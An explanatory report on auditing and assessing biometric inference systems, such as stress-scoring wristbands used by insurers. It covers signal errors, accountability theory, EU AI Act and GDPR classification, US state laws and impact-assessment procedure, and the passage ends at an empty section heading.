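# Audits and impact assessments of algorithms that draw inferences from biometric data

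## Algorithms that read the body, and what holding them to account means

Biometric inference means analysing signals from a person's body to draw conclusions about their state or traits. The signals include pulse, sweat, voice, gaze, gait, facial movement and the electrical activity of the brain. The conclusions range from age and health to emotion, stress and intent. Polygraph examiners have recorded blood pressure and similar measures since the early twentieth century to infer whether someone is lying. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* (2022) describes how advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have since brought such inferences into supermarkets, job interviews and hospital wards.

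Someone can lose a job or money because of a wrong inference, and the organisations behind these systems usually know far more about them than the people being measured. Impact assessments and audits are two ways to narrow that gap in knowledge. An impact assessment, normally done before a system is used, examines and documents whom the system may harm, how, and what its owners will do about it. An audit evaluates a system or an organisation against stated criteria, so that someone has to answer for the result.

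### Identification, verification and inference

Most people meet biometrics at a passport gate or on a locked phone, where the machine's job is to settle who they are. The Tony Blair Institute separates that job from inference:

- Identification asks "who is this?" Police compare a face in a crowd with the many faces on a watchlist.
- Verification asks "is this the person they claim to be?" A bank compares a caller's voice with the one recording it holds for that customer.
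- Inference asks "what state or trait does this person have?" Software at a supermarket checkout estimates from a shopper's face whether he is old enough to buy alcohol.

The checkout software doesn't need the shopper's name. An operator can still combine identification with inference, as a school would if it first recognised a pupil and then estimated her attention. The difference between the two tasks matters in law because EU data protection law ties its definition of biometric data to unique identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) point out that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, does not.

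### Signals and uses

Call centres use voice software to estimate a customer's mood and prompt the agent to adjust during the call. The same technique can be used on staff. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives call centres that track their employees' anger by webcam and voice as an example of what the AI Act bans. In recruitment, the American company HireVue scored candidates on their facial expressions and speech during video interviews. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the company dropped the facial analysis in January 2021 over worries about its reputation.

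In cars, cameras track the driver's gaze and posture for signs of drowsiness or distraction, and developers have also tried to infer drivers' emotions from heart rate and skin conductance. Headsets pick up brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Should machines be allowed to 'read our minds'?* (Vidal Bustamante, Alama-Maruta and colleagues, 2022) describes the Muse headband, which turns those readings into weather sounds meant to help the wearer relax, and Chinese firms that put sensors in workers' caps to estimate concentration and rage. *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (Global Workplace Law and Policy, 2025) adds earbuds, chest straps and headbands built into hard hats, and notes that these products may not provide the insights their makers claim.

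Wristbands are the most familiar example. Several Fitbit models measure heart rate and skin conductance and combine them with sleep and exercise data into a daily "stress management score". For a private user, an inaccurate score may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary breathing exercise, but it could do more harm if an employer or insurer relied on it.

### One inference, from the skin to the premium

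In a hypothetical case, a company makes a wristband that estimates mood and stress from pulse and skin conductance. It supplies the wristband to a life insurer, which gives it to policyholders and uses their stress scores to price their cover. Under the AI Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the wristband company is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The insurer is the deployer because it uses the system on people. The wearer is an affected person, as is anyone else who bears the result, such as a husband whose joint policy costs more because of his wife's readings.

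**Sensor.** The band shines light into the skin and measures how much returns, which varies as each heartbeat changes the volume of blood in the vessels. Electrodes measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight, controls the sweat glands. Wearable sensors are small and sit loosely, and *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable monitoring, treats movement as a dominant source of error in pulse readings. *Beyond EDA* (Sosa, Fontecchio and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies of stress and arousal detection, cites an experiment in which even ordinary computer use disturbed both signals at the wrist.

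**Cleaned signal.** Software then filters out movement, discards unusable stretches and splits skin conductance into a slow baseline and bursts lasting a few seconds. A weak filter leaves noise in, but one that is too strong also removes real responses. Gaps in the data may not fall at random, so a program that simply skips them can bias the results. Vidal Bustamante and colleagues report a study of people with schizophrenia in which the amount of missing movement and location data was correlated with symptom severity.

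**Features.** The program next reduces minutes of signal to a few numbers. One of them is heart-rate variability, the unevenness of the time between beats. A common version takes the difference between each interval and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Four intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds differ by 50, 60 and 50, which gives a variability of about 54 milliseconds. If the sensor misses the beat between the two middle intervals, they merge into one of 1,640 milliseconds, and the variability rises to about 820. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* explains that stress tends to raise heart rate and lower its variability. An error of this kind therefore makes a tense wearer look calm if the cleaning stage doesn't catch it.

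A statistical **model** turns the features into a score. Its developers train it on recordings labelled as stressed or not. These labels, known as the ground truth, come from laboratory tasks such as public speaking or timed arithmetic, or from the participants' own reports. The main danger here is that the model has learned patterns specific to the people in the recordings and little about stress in general. Sosa and colleagues describe models that were almost perfect on people in their training data but performed very poorly on anyone else. They also give figures from one research team that tested skin conductance alone. On one dataset, with three quarters of the data used for training and the rest for testing, accuracy was about 92%. On another, where the team tested each person with a model trained only on the others, accuracy was 75% and the F1 score was 0.08. (F1 falls towards zero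 when a model misses most stressed moments or raises mostly false alarms.) The datasets differ, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to testing on new people. Performance on new people still matters for an insurer, because its customers would not have been in the training data.

Someone has to choose the label for a score, deciding, say, that anything above 70 will appear on the screen as "stressed". The label can imply more than the measurement supports. Sosa and colleagues emphasize that skin conductance tracks arousal, which also rises with excitement, exercise and heat, while burnout and depression can come with low arousal. "Mood" goes even further beyond the evidence, since neither signal does much to separate pleasant arousal from unpleasant. Scientists dispute whether emotions have reliable bodily signatures at all.

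Finally, the insurer decides how the stress scores affect the premium. It might average them over a year or react to a single bad week, and it might or might not let an employee overrule the result. Even if the scores measured stress perfectly, the insurer would need separate evidence that this kind of stress predicts early death well enough to justify a higher premium.

| Stage | What comes out | Who controls it |
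|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Raw pulse and conductance | Component maker; the wearer, through fit |
| Cleaned signal | Usable stretches, with gaps | Provider, or its software supplier |
| Features | Heart-rate variability, conductance bursts | Provider |
| Model | A score | Provider, and whoever collected the training data |
| Label | "Stressed", "low mood" | Provider |
| Decision | A change in the premium | Deployer |

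In practice, the provider's rows may refer to several firms. Wang and Ahmed (2023), in *Bodily harms*, a study for the digital rights group Access Now, found that one company often makes the sensor, another sells the algorithm as a software package and a third assembles the product. They argue that such supply chains leave gaps in oversight and make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm. They also warn of "function creep", in which a tool built for one purpose is used for another, as would happen if a wristband designed to help people relax were later used to price life insurance.

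### Accountability as a relation

The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens set out to give a narrower meaning to "accountable", which is often used as vague praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

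In this example, the insurer is the actor and an insurance supervisor is the forum. The supervisor demands the evidence behind the stress score and asks why the maker tested the band only on young office workers. It finds the answer unconvincing and orders the insurer to stop using the score. If the maker had only posted its accuracy figures on a website, no particular body could have questioned it about them. That would have been transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it.

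A consequence must be possible, but it need not be a fine, and the forum need not impose it. Bovens points to ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, and to audit offices, whose findings have effect because a parliament acts on them. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the scheme to AI and says bluntly that there is no accountability without sanction. He also adds a last step, updating the system, because he sees better future conduct as the purpose of accountability.

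Kun sometimes treats the AI itself as the party that answers to the forum. That seems a mistake for a wristband, which has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, trace the confusion to the grammar of the phrase "algorithmic accountability", which leads people to look for accountability inside the algorithm, when it lies in relations between developers, regulators and the public. They also think Bovens's pair needs a third party. A regulator that deals only with companies tends to drift towards their view of what is reasonable, so the people a system affects need a way to challenge the regulator too, usually through the courts.

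A forum also has to find the right actor, which is difficult when many people contributed to an outcome, because an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The insurer can blame the maker, and the maker can blame its sensor supplier. One remedy he describes is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it assign blame internally. The legal roles of provider and deployer work similarly, since each attaches duties to a whole organisation.

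### Before use, at a set point, during use

An impact assessment gives an account in advance. Before the insurer ships the first band, it writes down which customers a false reading would hurt and what it will do for them. Bovens defines accountability as retrospective, so an assessment that nobody examines afterwards is not accountability. But he also observes that actors who expect hard questions adjust beforehand, and a written assessment lets the forum compare what the insurer wrote with what happened later.

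An audit tests the account at a set point, but people use the word in different ways. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) found it used both for a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as racial bias in a system's outputs, and for a broad inspection of compliance with rules. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that some laws and policies that mention audits may mean only a self-assessment. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is stricter, requiring auditors to work separately from the engineers who built the system, evaluate a specific target against stated expectations, and aim at accountability. Such an audit can take place before, during or after deployment, so timing does not distinguish it from an impact assessment.

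Auditors differ in how independent they are of the companies they audit. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract with the audited company "internal", even if it is a separate firm. An "external" auditor, such as a journalist or an academic, has no contract and often struggles to get access. Here, a "third-party audit" means one by a body independent of both the provider and the deployer, though this definition does not settle who pays for it. Independence does not guarantee results. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies alongside the work of regulators, journalists, law firms and others, and concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability they are meant to produce.

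Monitoring continues while the system is in use. Under the AI Act's "post-market monitoring", the provider collects and reviews experience from use so that it can correct faults quickly. Wearables need this more than most products because their software changes without notice, so an audit of the wristband in March may no longer apply in June. Vidal Bustamante and colleagues mention a researcher who downloaded data from the same Apple Watch twice and got different datasets, probably because Apple had changed its processing in between.

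### Why these inferences are hard to contest

A customer whose bank wrongly records a missed payment can produce a statement, but a wearer whose band recorded high stress on Tuesday afternoon has no outside record of her state. She can say that she felt fine. Self-reports like hers often supply the training labels, as *Mental Stress Detection Using Physiological Sensors and Artificial Intelligence* describes, so a provider may have relied on people's word to build the model and then trusted its output over the wearer's word. Her memory could be wrong, or influenced by the premium at stake, which makes the dispute harder to settle but is no reason to presume that the band is right.

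People can weigh their answers on an insurance form, but few can control biometric signals such as sweating. Vidal Bustamante and colleagues worry that institutions will come to judge people on involuntary reactions and on intentions they never acted on. The Tony Blair Institute expects people to start policing the signals they can partly control, such as tone of voice and facial expression, to suit the algorithm.

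Many people also never learn that they were measured. In 2021 police in the Indian city of Lucknow announced cameras that would scan women's faces in the street for distress. A woman walking past would have had no score to dispute. Wang and Ahmed note that voice systems also record bystanders who never consented. The wristband's wearer knows she has it on, but she may not know that it estimates her mood or that the estimate reaches the people who set her premium. Even if she finds out, her challenge has to start from whatever records the maker and the insurer chose to keep. Metcalf and colleagues observe that developers do most of the documenting themselves and have reasons not to look too closely for harm, since knowing about a danger can make them liable for it.

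## Finding out which rules apply to a system

The system's legal classification determines which records the wristband's maker and the insurer must keep and which checks they must pass. The two EU laws that matter most are data protection law, where the classification depends on the kind of data, and the AI Act, where it depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do.

### One pulse reading, two definitions

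The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics as biometric only if it allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition is almost the same but omits the identification condition, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act is meant to also cover systems that use data about the body for purposes other than identification. The draft guidelines list heartbeats, electrocardiograms and brain recordings as possible sources of biometric data.

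Suppose a wearable band measures a pulse of 92 beats a minute. Thousands of other people have the same pulse, so the number does not identify anyone and is not biometric data under the GDPR. If the maker used the distinctive shape of the wearer's heartbeat to unlock the app, the same sensor would produce biometric data under both the GDPR and the AI Act. When the software uses the wearer's pulse to estimate mood, the data meet only the AI Act's definition.

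The GDPR may protect a sensor reading as health data, meaning personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2015 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's group of national data protection regulators, advised that raw sensor data count as health data if someone can use them, alone or with other data, to draw a conclusion about a person's health or health risks, whether or not the conclusion is accurate. A pulse shown briefly on a gym treadmill and not stored would probably not qualify. A year of resting pulse readings in an insurer's customer file almost certainly would, and so would a model's label of "low mood", even if it were wrong.

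A company can breach the GDPR even when the data it processes falls outside the special categories. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes the 2022 case of Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. The Hungarian regulator treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but still found breaches of several GDPR principles and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

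The Future of Privacy Forum also questions whether the two definitions differ. Under Recital 14, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's concept. If a court read this as importing the GDPR's condition about identification, most emotion recognition would fall outside the Act. The Commission cites the same recital for the opposite conclusion. Its reading seems better, because the alternative would leave the Act's rules on emotion recognition with very little to apply to.

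### Working through the AI Act

Classification starts with the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Anyone classifying the wristband should therefore collect all of these. A disclaimer in the small print does little to change the intended purpose if the provider's adverts promise mood tracking. The provider must classify the product before selling it. Human review of the scores does not change the purpose, so it can't lower the class by itself. A provider based outside the EU must follow the same rules if it sells the system there or if customers use the system's output there.

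The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine **prohibited practices**, including emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace and admissions as part of education, and the Dutch data protection authority adds home offices and online courses. The ban protects employees and students because they are in a weak position to refuse. The ban doesn't cover a shop that uses emotion recognition on its customers, although the Commission expects the shop to make sure that it doesn't also track staff.

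The text of the ban mentions emotions but not intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes both. It is therefore unclear whether an employer may use video calls to predict who is about to resign. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply the ban to intentions as well.

There is an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a therapeutic use requires a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't rely on the exception to prevent theft or fraud. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that systems for detecting burnout or depression at work remain prohibited.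 That is stricter than the words "medical reasons" suggest, since depression is a medical condition.

The other relevant ban is on biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their biometric data, when the aim is to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their politics, what they believe about religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union.

**High-risk systems** are lawful under the Act if they meet its requirements, though another law may still forbid a particular use. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes that put a system in this class. They include:

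- emotion recognition that the ban does not cover;
- biometric categorisation by the remaining sensitive traits, chiefly ethnic origin, genetic data and health;
- certain uses in fields such as employment, border control, and life and health insurance, whatever signal the system relies on.

The distinction between race and ethnic origin seems hard to apply. The Commission gives airport cameras that sort passengers by ethnic origin as an example of a high-risk system, but it is difficult to see how a camera could infer ethnic origin without also inferring race.

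In its draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies a smartwatch that monitors mood as high-risk, even if only the owner sees the result. It does the same for call-centre software that detects anger in customers' voices, whether or not the software identifies the caller, and for concert cameras that read faces and voices and direct guards to areas where the mood is turning aggressive. The Commission includes the cameras because they assess individuals in order to judge the crowd. This clarifies the definition, which the Future of Privacy Forum had read as leaving out groups.

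Other examples fall outside these biometric entries. Software that detects pain or a driver's drowsiness is detecting a physical state rather than an emotion. Estimating age or gender is biometric categorisation, but neither trait is sensitive under Article 9 of the GDPR. A system that estimates them can still be high-risk because of how it is used, for instance if border officials rely on it to assess the danger a traveller poses. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile, as long as the software doesn't infer that they are happy.

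A provider whose system appears in Annex III can still argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's health or behaviour, as a wristband does when it scores its wearer's stress. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the requirements.

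**Everything else** lies outside the high-risk class, though the GDPR still applies wherever personal data are involved.

These examples have less authority than the Act. The Commission published them in draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It had missed a deadline of 2 February, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that adoption was due by the end of the year. In early December, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presented the text as a draft. The separate guidelines on prohibited practices have been final since July 2025, according to BioDiritto, an Italian site on law and the life sciences. Neither set is binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret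 the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

### The wristband in four settings

The same band can fall into different classes depending on who uses it and why. In the first three rows of the table, its software estimates mood and stress. In the last row, the maker has replaced that software with a program that estimates only fatigue.

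| Setting | Class under the AI Act | Reason | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer buys it | High-risk | It infers emotions from biometric data | 2 December 2027 |
| An employer issues it to staff | Prohibited | It infers emotions at work, and general wellbeing is not a medical or safety reason | 2 February 2025 |
| A life insurer uses it to set prices | High-risk on two grounds | Emotion recognition; pricing of life insurance | 2 December 2027 |
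| A haulier uses it to detect fatigue | Not emotion recognition; high-risk if the haulier also manages staff with it | Fatigue is a physical state | 2 December 2027, if high-risk |

When a consumer buys the band for herself, the duties fall on the maker, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The ban still applies if wearing the band is voluntary, because the article has no exception for staff who agree. The article covers selling such systems as well as using them, so a maker that markets the band to employers for tracking stress is also in breach.

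Either emotion recognition or insurance pricing would be enough to make the life insurer's system high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives insurance pricing as an example of a high-risk purpose, but the entry in Annex III covers only life and health insurance. A car insurer that priced policies with the same stress score would be deploying a high-risk system only because of the emotion recognition. The difference matters because the pricing entry is what requires the life insurer to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). If the life insurer sells the band under its own name, it may also take on the provider's duties, as Barnes & Thornburg point out. If it offers the scheme through employers as part of a group policy, the workplace ban could apply after all.

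The haulier's legal position depends on keeping the system's purpose narrow. An alert that tells a tired driver to stop is close to the Commission's example. If the haulier uses the scores to evaluate drivers or to allocate shifts according to their personal traits, the system becomes high-risk under the entry on employment. If the dashboard also shows that a driver is angry, the haulier is inferring emotions at work and must justify that separately under the safety exception.

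### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. They were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

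Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty in Article 50 to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them. An insurer that launched the wristband scheme in early 2027 would therefore have to inform its customers and comply with the GDPR, but would not have to meet the high-risk requirements for most of that year.

Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Wearables receive frequent software updates, so how long they stay exempt will largely depend on which updates count as significant, and makers have a reason to describe each one as minor.

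### Whether stress is an emotion

The preamble to the AI Act includes happiness, sadness, anger and shame among its examples of emotions, and gives pain and fatigue as examples of physical states. Stress appears in neither group but could belong to both, since people use the word for a feeling of strain and for the bodily response, such as a faster pulse and sweating.

The European Commission's guidance suggests that stress counts as an emotion. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets emotion broadly and rejects attempts to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission also refuses to extend the medical and safety exception to stress monitoring at work, which would not need an exception if it fell outside the ban. This is only an inference from non-binding guidance, and a court could disagree. The Future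 of Privacy Forum also finds "mood" unclear, because the guidelines don't distinguish it from emotion. The smartwatch example in the later draft suggests that the Commission sees no important difference between them.

If the maker only renames its "stress score" an "arousal index", the same rules should still apply, because an authority can look at other evidence of the intended purpose. It may find that the developers trained the model on people's reports of feeling stressed, or that the maker promised employers a calmer workforce in a brochure.

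The case is harder if the maker sincerely drops the emotional claim, retrains the model and sells a measure of bodily arousal. Skin conductance does track arousal, so this would describe what the band measures more accurately. It might also take the product out of the emotion recognition class, even though a manager could still read a high score as stress. The closest example in the guidance is the broadcaster that counts smiles. By analogy, a screen that shows only pulse and sweat levels infers no emotion, even if the person watching it does. But if the employer feeds those numbers into a second program that labels workers as tense, the European Commission would treat the two programs as one system, because it assesses linked components by their combined purpose.

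How much a maker gains by relabeling a product depends on the customer. Auditors should be most suspicious of new labels on products sold to employers, because relabeling could make a prohibited product lawful. A maker selling to a life insurer gains almost nothing, because the entry on insurance pricing applies whether the product produces a stress score, an arousal index or a count of steps.

Calling the output a health measure creates other problems. Using biometric data to assign people to health categories is itself a high-risk purpose. The Commission gives the example of software that infers the stage of a disease from a patient's gait. The maker's product may also count as a medical device.

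### Medical device or wellness product

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing is not. A wristband with the same sensors and model is therefore a wellness product if its manufacturer claims that it "helps you unwind", but a medical device if the manufacturer claims that it "detects depression".

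A medical device can be classed as high-risk under the AI Act by a second route. According to Skadden, this route covers an AI system that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass a third-party conformity assessment under certain existing EU laws. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment, which a notified body carries out. A maker might accept this assessment in order to sell to employers, because the workplace exception for therapeutic uses requires a CE-marked medical device. The maker would then have to show that the band works for its claimed medical purpose, and the employer still could not use it for general stress monitoring.

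The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also separates medical devices from wellness products by their intended use. Its general wellness policy treats stress management as a wellness purpose, and the agency does not expect makers of low-risk wellness products to seek clearance before selling them. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although WHOOP had presented it as a wellness tool. In January 2026 the agency relaxed the policy to let wearables estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes under certain conditions.

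An American company can probably sell a stress-tracking wristband without prior FDA review. In the EU, the same band falls outside medical device law if the company makes no medical claims for it, but it is still classed as high-risk because it is an emotion recognition system.

### State laws in the United States

No US federal law sorts emotion recognition systems into classes as the AI Act does. Much of the relevant law is state law, which mostly regulates by type of data rather than by the purpose of the inference.

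The best-known biometric privacy law in the United States is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric identifiers, and it lets individuals sue companies that don't. The identifiers it covers are fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Software that maps a job applicant's face to estimate enthusiasm may therefore fall under the law. A wristband that measures only pulse and skin conductance does not, because neither is on the list.

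Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is a better fit. It protects information about a consumer's physical or mental health, including vital signs, bodily functions, and health information that a company infers with an algorithm. But its definition of a consumer leaves out people acting as employees, whereas the AI Act is strictest in the workplace. The Washington law therefore gives considerable protection to someone who buys the wristband for herself, but none to someone who receives it from her employer.

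Several states have also passed laws on neural data, and their definitions differ in ways that matter for the wristband. In 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to data from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system. Colorado protects these data only if a company uses or intends to use them for identification, the same gap as in the GDPR. California has no such condition but excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. California also requires risk assessments for some processing of sensitive data. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). Montana excludes the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate.

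A headband that records brain activity fits all of these definitions except Colorado's, which it meets only if the company uses the recordings for identification. The wristband is harder to classify. The nerves that control sweating belong to the peripheral nervous system, so a Californian wearer could argue that skin conductance measures neural activity. The maker would reply that its electrodes measure sweat, and that it only infers nerve activity from the sweat. The exclusion in California's law seems to favour the maker. A wearer in Connecticut could not make this argument, because the nerves that control sweating lie outside the brain and spinal cord.

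These statutes protect data according to where the signal comes from. If a Californian company estimates someone's anger from a brain recording, the recording is neural data, but the neural-data rule does not apply if the company makes the same estimate from the person's voice.

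## Carrying out an impact assessment

Once the life insurer knows that its wristband scheme is high-risk, it has to work out whom the scheme could harm before it hands out any wristbands. EU law requires it to do this in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR and, once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, also in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A shop that used similar mood software on its customers would usually need to do only the DPIA.

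### Who must assess, and who sees the result

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to carry out a DPIA when the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The insurer uses health data on a large scale and evaluates people automatically to make decisions that seriously affect them, both of which Article 35 gives as examples of high-risk processing.

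Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces how negotiators narrowed the duty to carry out a FRIA, which in the European Parliament's version covered nearly every deployer of a high-risk system. The final Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and private businesses that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

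That leaves out most private users of emotion recognition, including concert organisers that use cameras to detect aggressive moods and call centres that detect customers' anger. According to the preamble to the Act, life and health insurers are an exception because the price of their cover can affect people's livelihoods and a badly designed system can shut people out of it. This doesn't justify leaving out the concert organiser, whose guards may eject someone over a misread face. The system's provider must consider fundamental rights in its own risk management, but it can't know how each organisation using the system will act on the output.

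The 2026 amendment kept this scope but changed how the two assessments fit together. Under the earlier wording, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, the FRIA "shall complement" an existing DPIA. Under the amended text, which Osborne Clarke set out, a deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and the official questionnaire must allow this. The insurer can therefore describe its data flows once for both assessments.

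California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, cover the training of a system, which Article 27 does not. A business above the law's size thresholds must assess the risks before certain kinds of processing, including using Californians' personal information to train emotion recognition technology. The wristband's maker would therefore have to assess its training before it had any customers. An insurer would more likely need an assessment because it processes sensitive personal information, since the regulations leave insurance out of their list of "significant decisions".

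Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment applies only to the federal government. Departments fill in a questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as review by outside experts.

| Instrument | Trigger | Author | Content | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
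| DPIA | Processing likely to create a high risk | Controller | Description, necessity, risks, measures | Data protection authority, if a high risk remains | Optional |
| FRIA | First use of certain high-risk AI | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scorers, life and health insurers | Use, people affected, specific harms, human oversight, complaints | Market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act | Article 27 does not require it |
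| California risk assessment | Listed activities, including training emotion recognition | Business | Purpose, data, benefits, risks to privacy, safeguards | State privacy agency: a summary, and the full report on request | Not required |
| Canadian assessment | Automated decisions by federal departments | Department | Questionnaire with a score | Anyone, through a government website | Required |

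### Describing the scheme and testing whether it is necessary

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a common template for DPIAs in March 2026 and invited comments until June. It plans for every authority to adopt the final version or make its own template compatible. Organisations may still choose their own method, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*. The Irish law firm Matheson reports in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that a proposed change to the GDPR could make a common template compulsory. With small adjustments, the template's order also suits a FRIA.

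An insurer carrying out an impact assessment begins by describing the system and the decision it is used to make. Suppose the insurer sells one-year life insurance policies to 40,000 people. An app on the wearer's phone calculates a stress score and sends the insurer one average a year, and the insurer refuses to renew the policy of anyone whose average is above 80. A description that said only "we process wellness data to improve our service" would leave out the refusals, which are what hurt people. In EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), the board asks controllers to trace the data from collection to deletion, name every company that handles them, and state what the assessment leaves out and why.

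The next step is to list everyone affected. The 40,000 wearers are easy to count, but an assessor may overlook a husband insured on the same policy, someone who refuses to wear the band, a wearer whose heart medication slows her pulse, or one with a condition that makes him sweat heavily. Article 27 requires the deployer to list groups as well as individuals. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, recommends that assessors also consider harm to society as a whole. Life insurance works by sharing risk, and if every insurer turned away stressed customers, some of the people who most need cover would find none.

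The insurer then tests whether the scheme is necessary, or whether less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. The goal has to be specific, because a vague one such as "innovation" could justify almost any scheme. If the goal is to predict early deaths, the insurer should test whether the band's stress scores improve on predictions from information it already has, such as age, smoking habits and medical questionnaires. If they don't, the scheme fails at this point. (Whether the band actually measures stress needs a separate test.) If the goal is to help customers relax, the band could do that without sending the insurer any data.

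A scheme that passes this test must also be proportionate. A slightly better forecast of deaths may not justify measuring people's bodies day and night.

### Finding the harms

The EDPB tells controllers to look first for risks that "exist even if everything works exactly as designed", and leaves accidents, attacks and unlawful use to a later step. Engineers, by contrast, tend to look for failures, such as a data leak or a broken sensor. The EDPB's order suits biometric inference because even a perfectly accurate stress score would reveal to the insurer that a customer had had a very difficult year.

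Assessors can find a long list of harms to check for in research on employees. In *A Systematic Review of Biometric Monitoring in the Workplace*, Awumey, Das and Forlizzi (2024) reviewed 129 papers about AI that monitors workers' bodies. They grouped the harms into those that arise when developers build a system, when an employer introduces it, and when it monitors workers. In the last phase, for example, workers make an extra effort to display the right feelings so that unreliable software won't flag them.

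Other harms begin much earlier. Some developers trained emotion recognition models on expressions of actors, who were only simulating the emotions. One team built a model to estimate the metabolic rate of ageing workers and noted that it could also estimate their age, gender and fitness. Brain recordings and movement data may reveal mental illness or disorders of the muscles and joints, even if nobody was looking for them. Awumey and colleagues also cite a study of 86 patents for emotion recognition at work, which described uses such as deciding whom to lay off and promoting employees who seem positive towards customers.

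The review doesn't show how common these harms are. Of the 95 papers it used on the development phase, 57 were technical descriptions of applications, so many of the harms are risks the reviewers saw in a design rather than observed harms. Insurance also differs from employment because a policyholder can leave more easily than an employee, but the band's wearers would feel similar pressure to seem calm. The insurer should ask what else a year of pulse data could reveal about them. It will need the maker's help, because the maker knows far more about what went into the model.

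### Rating each right separately

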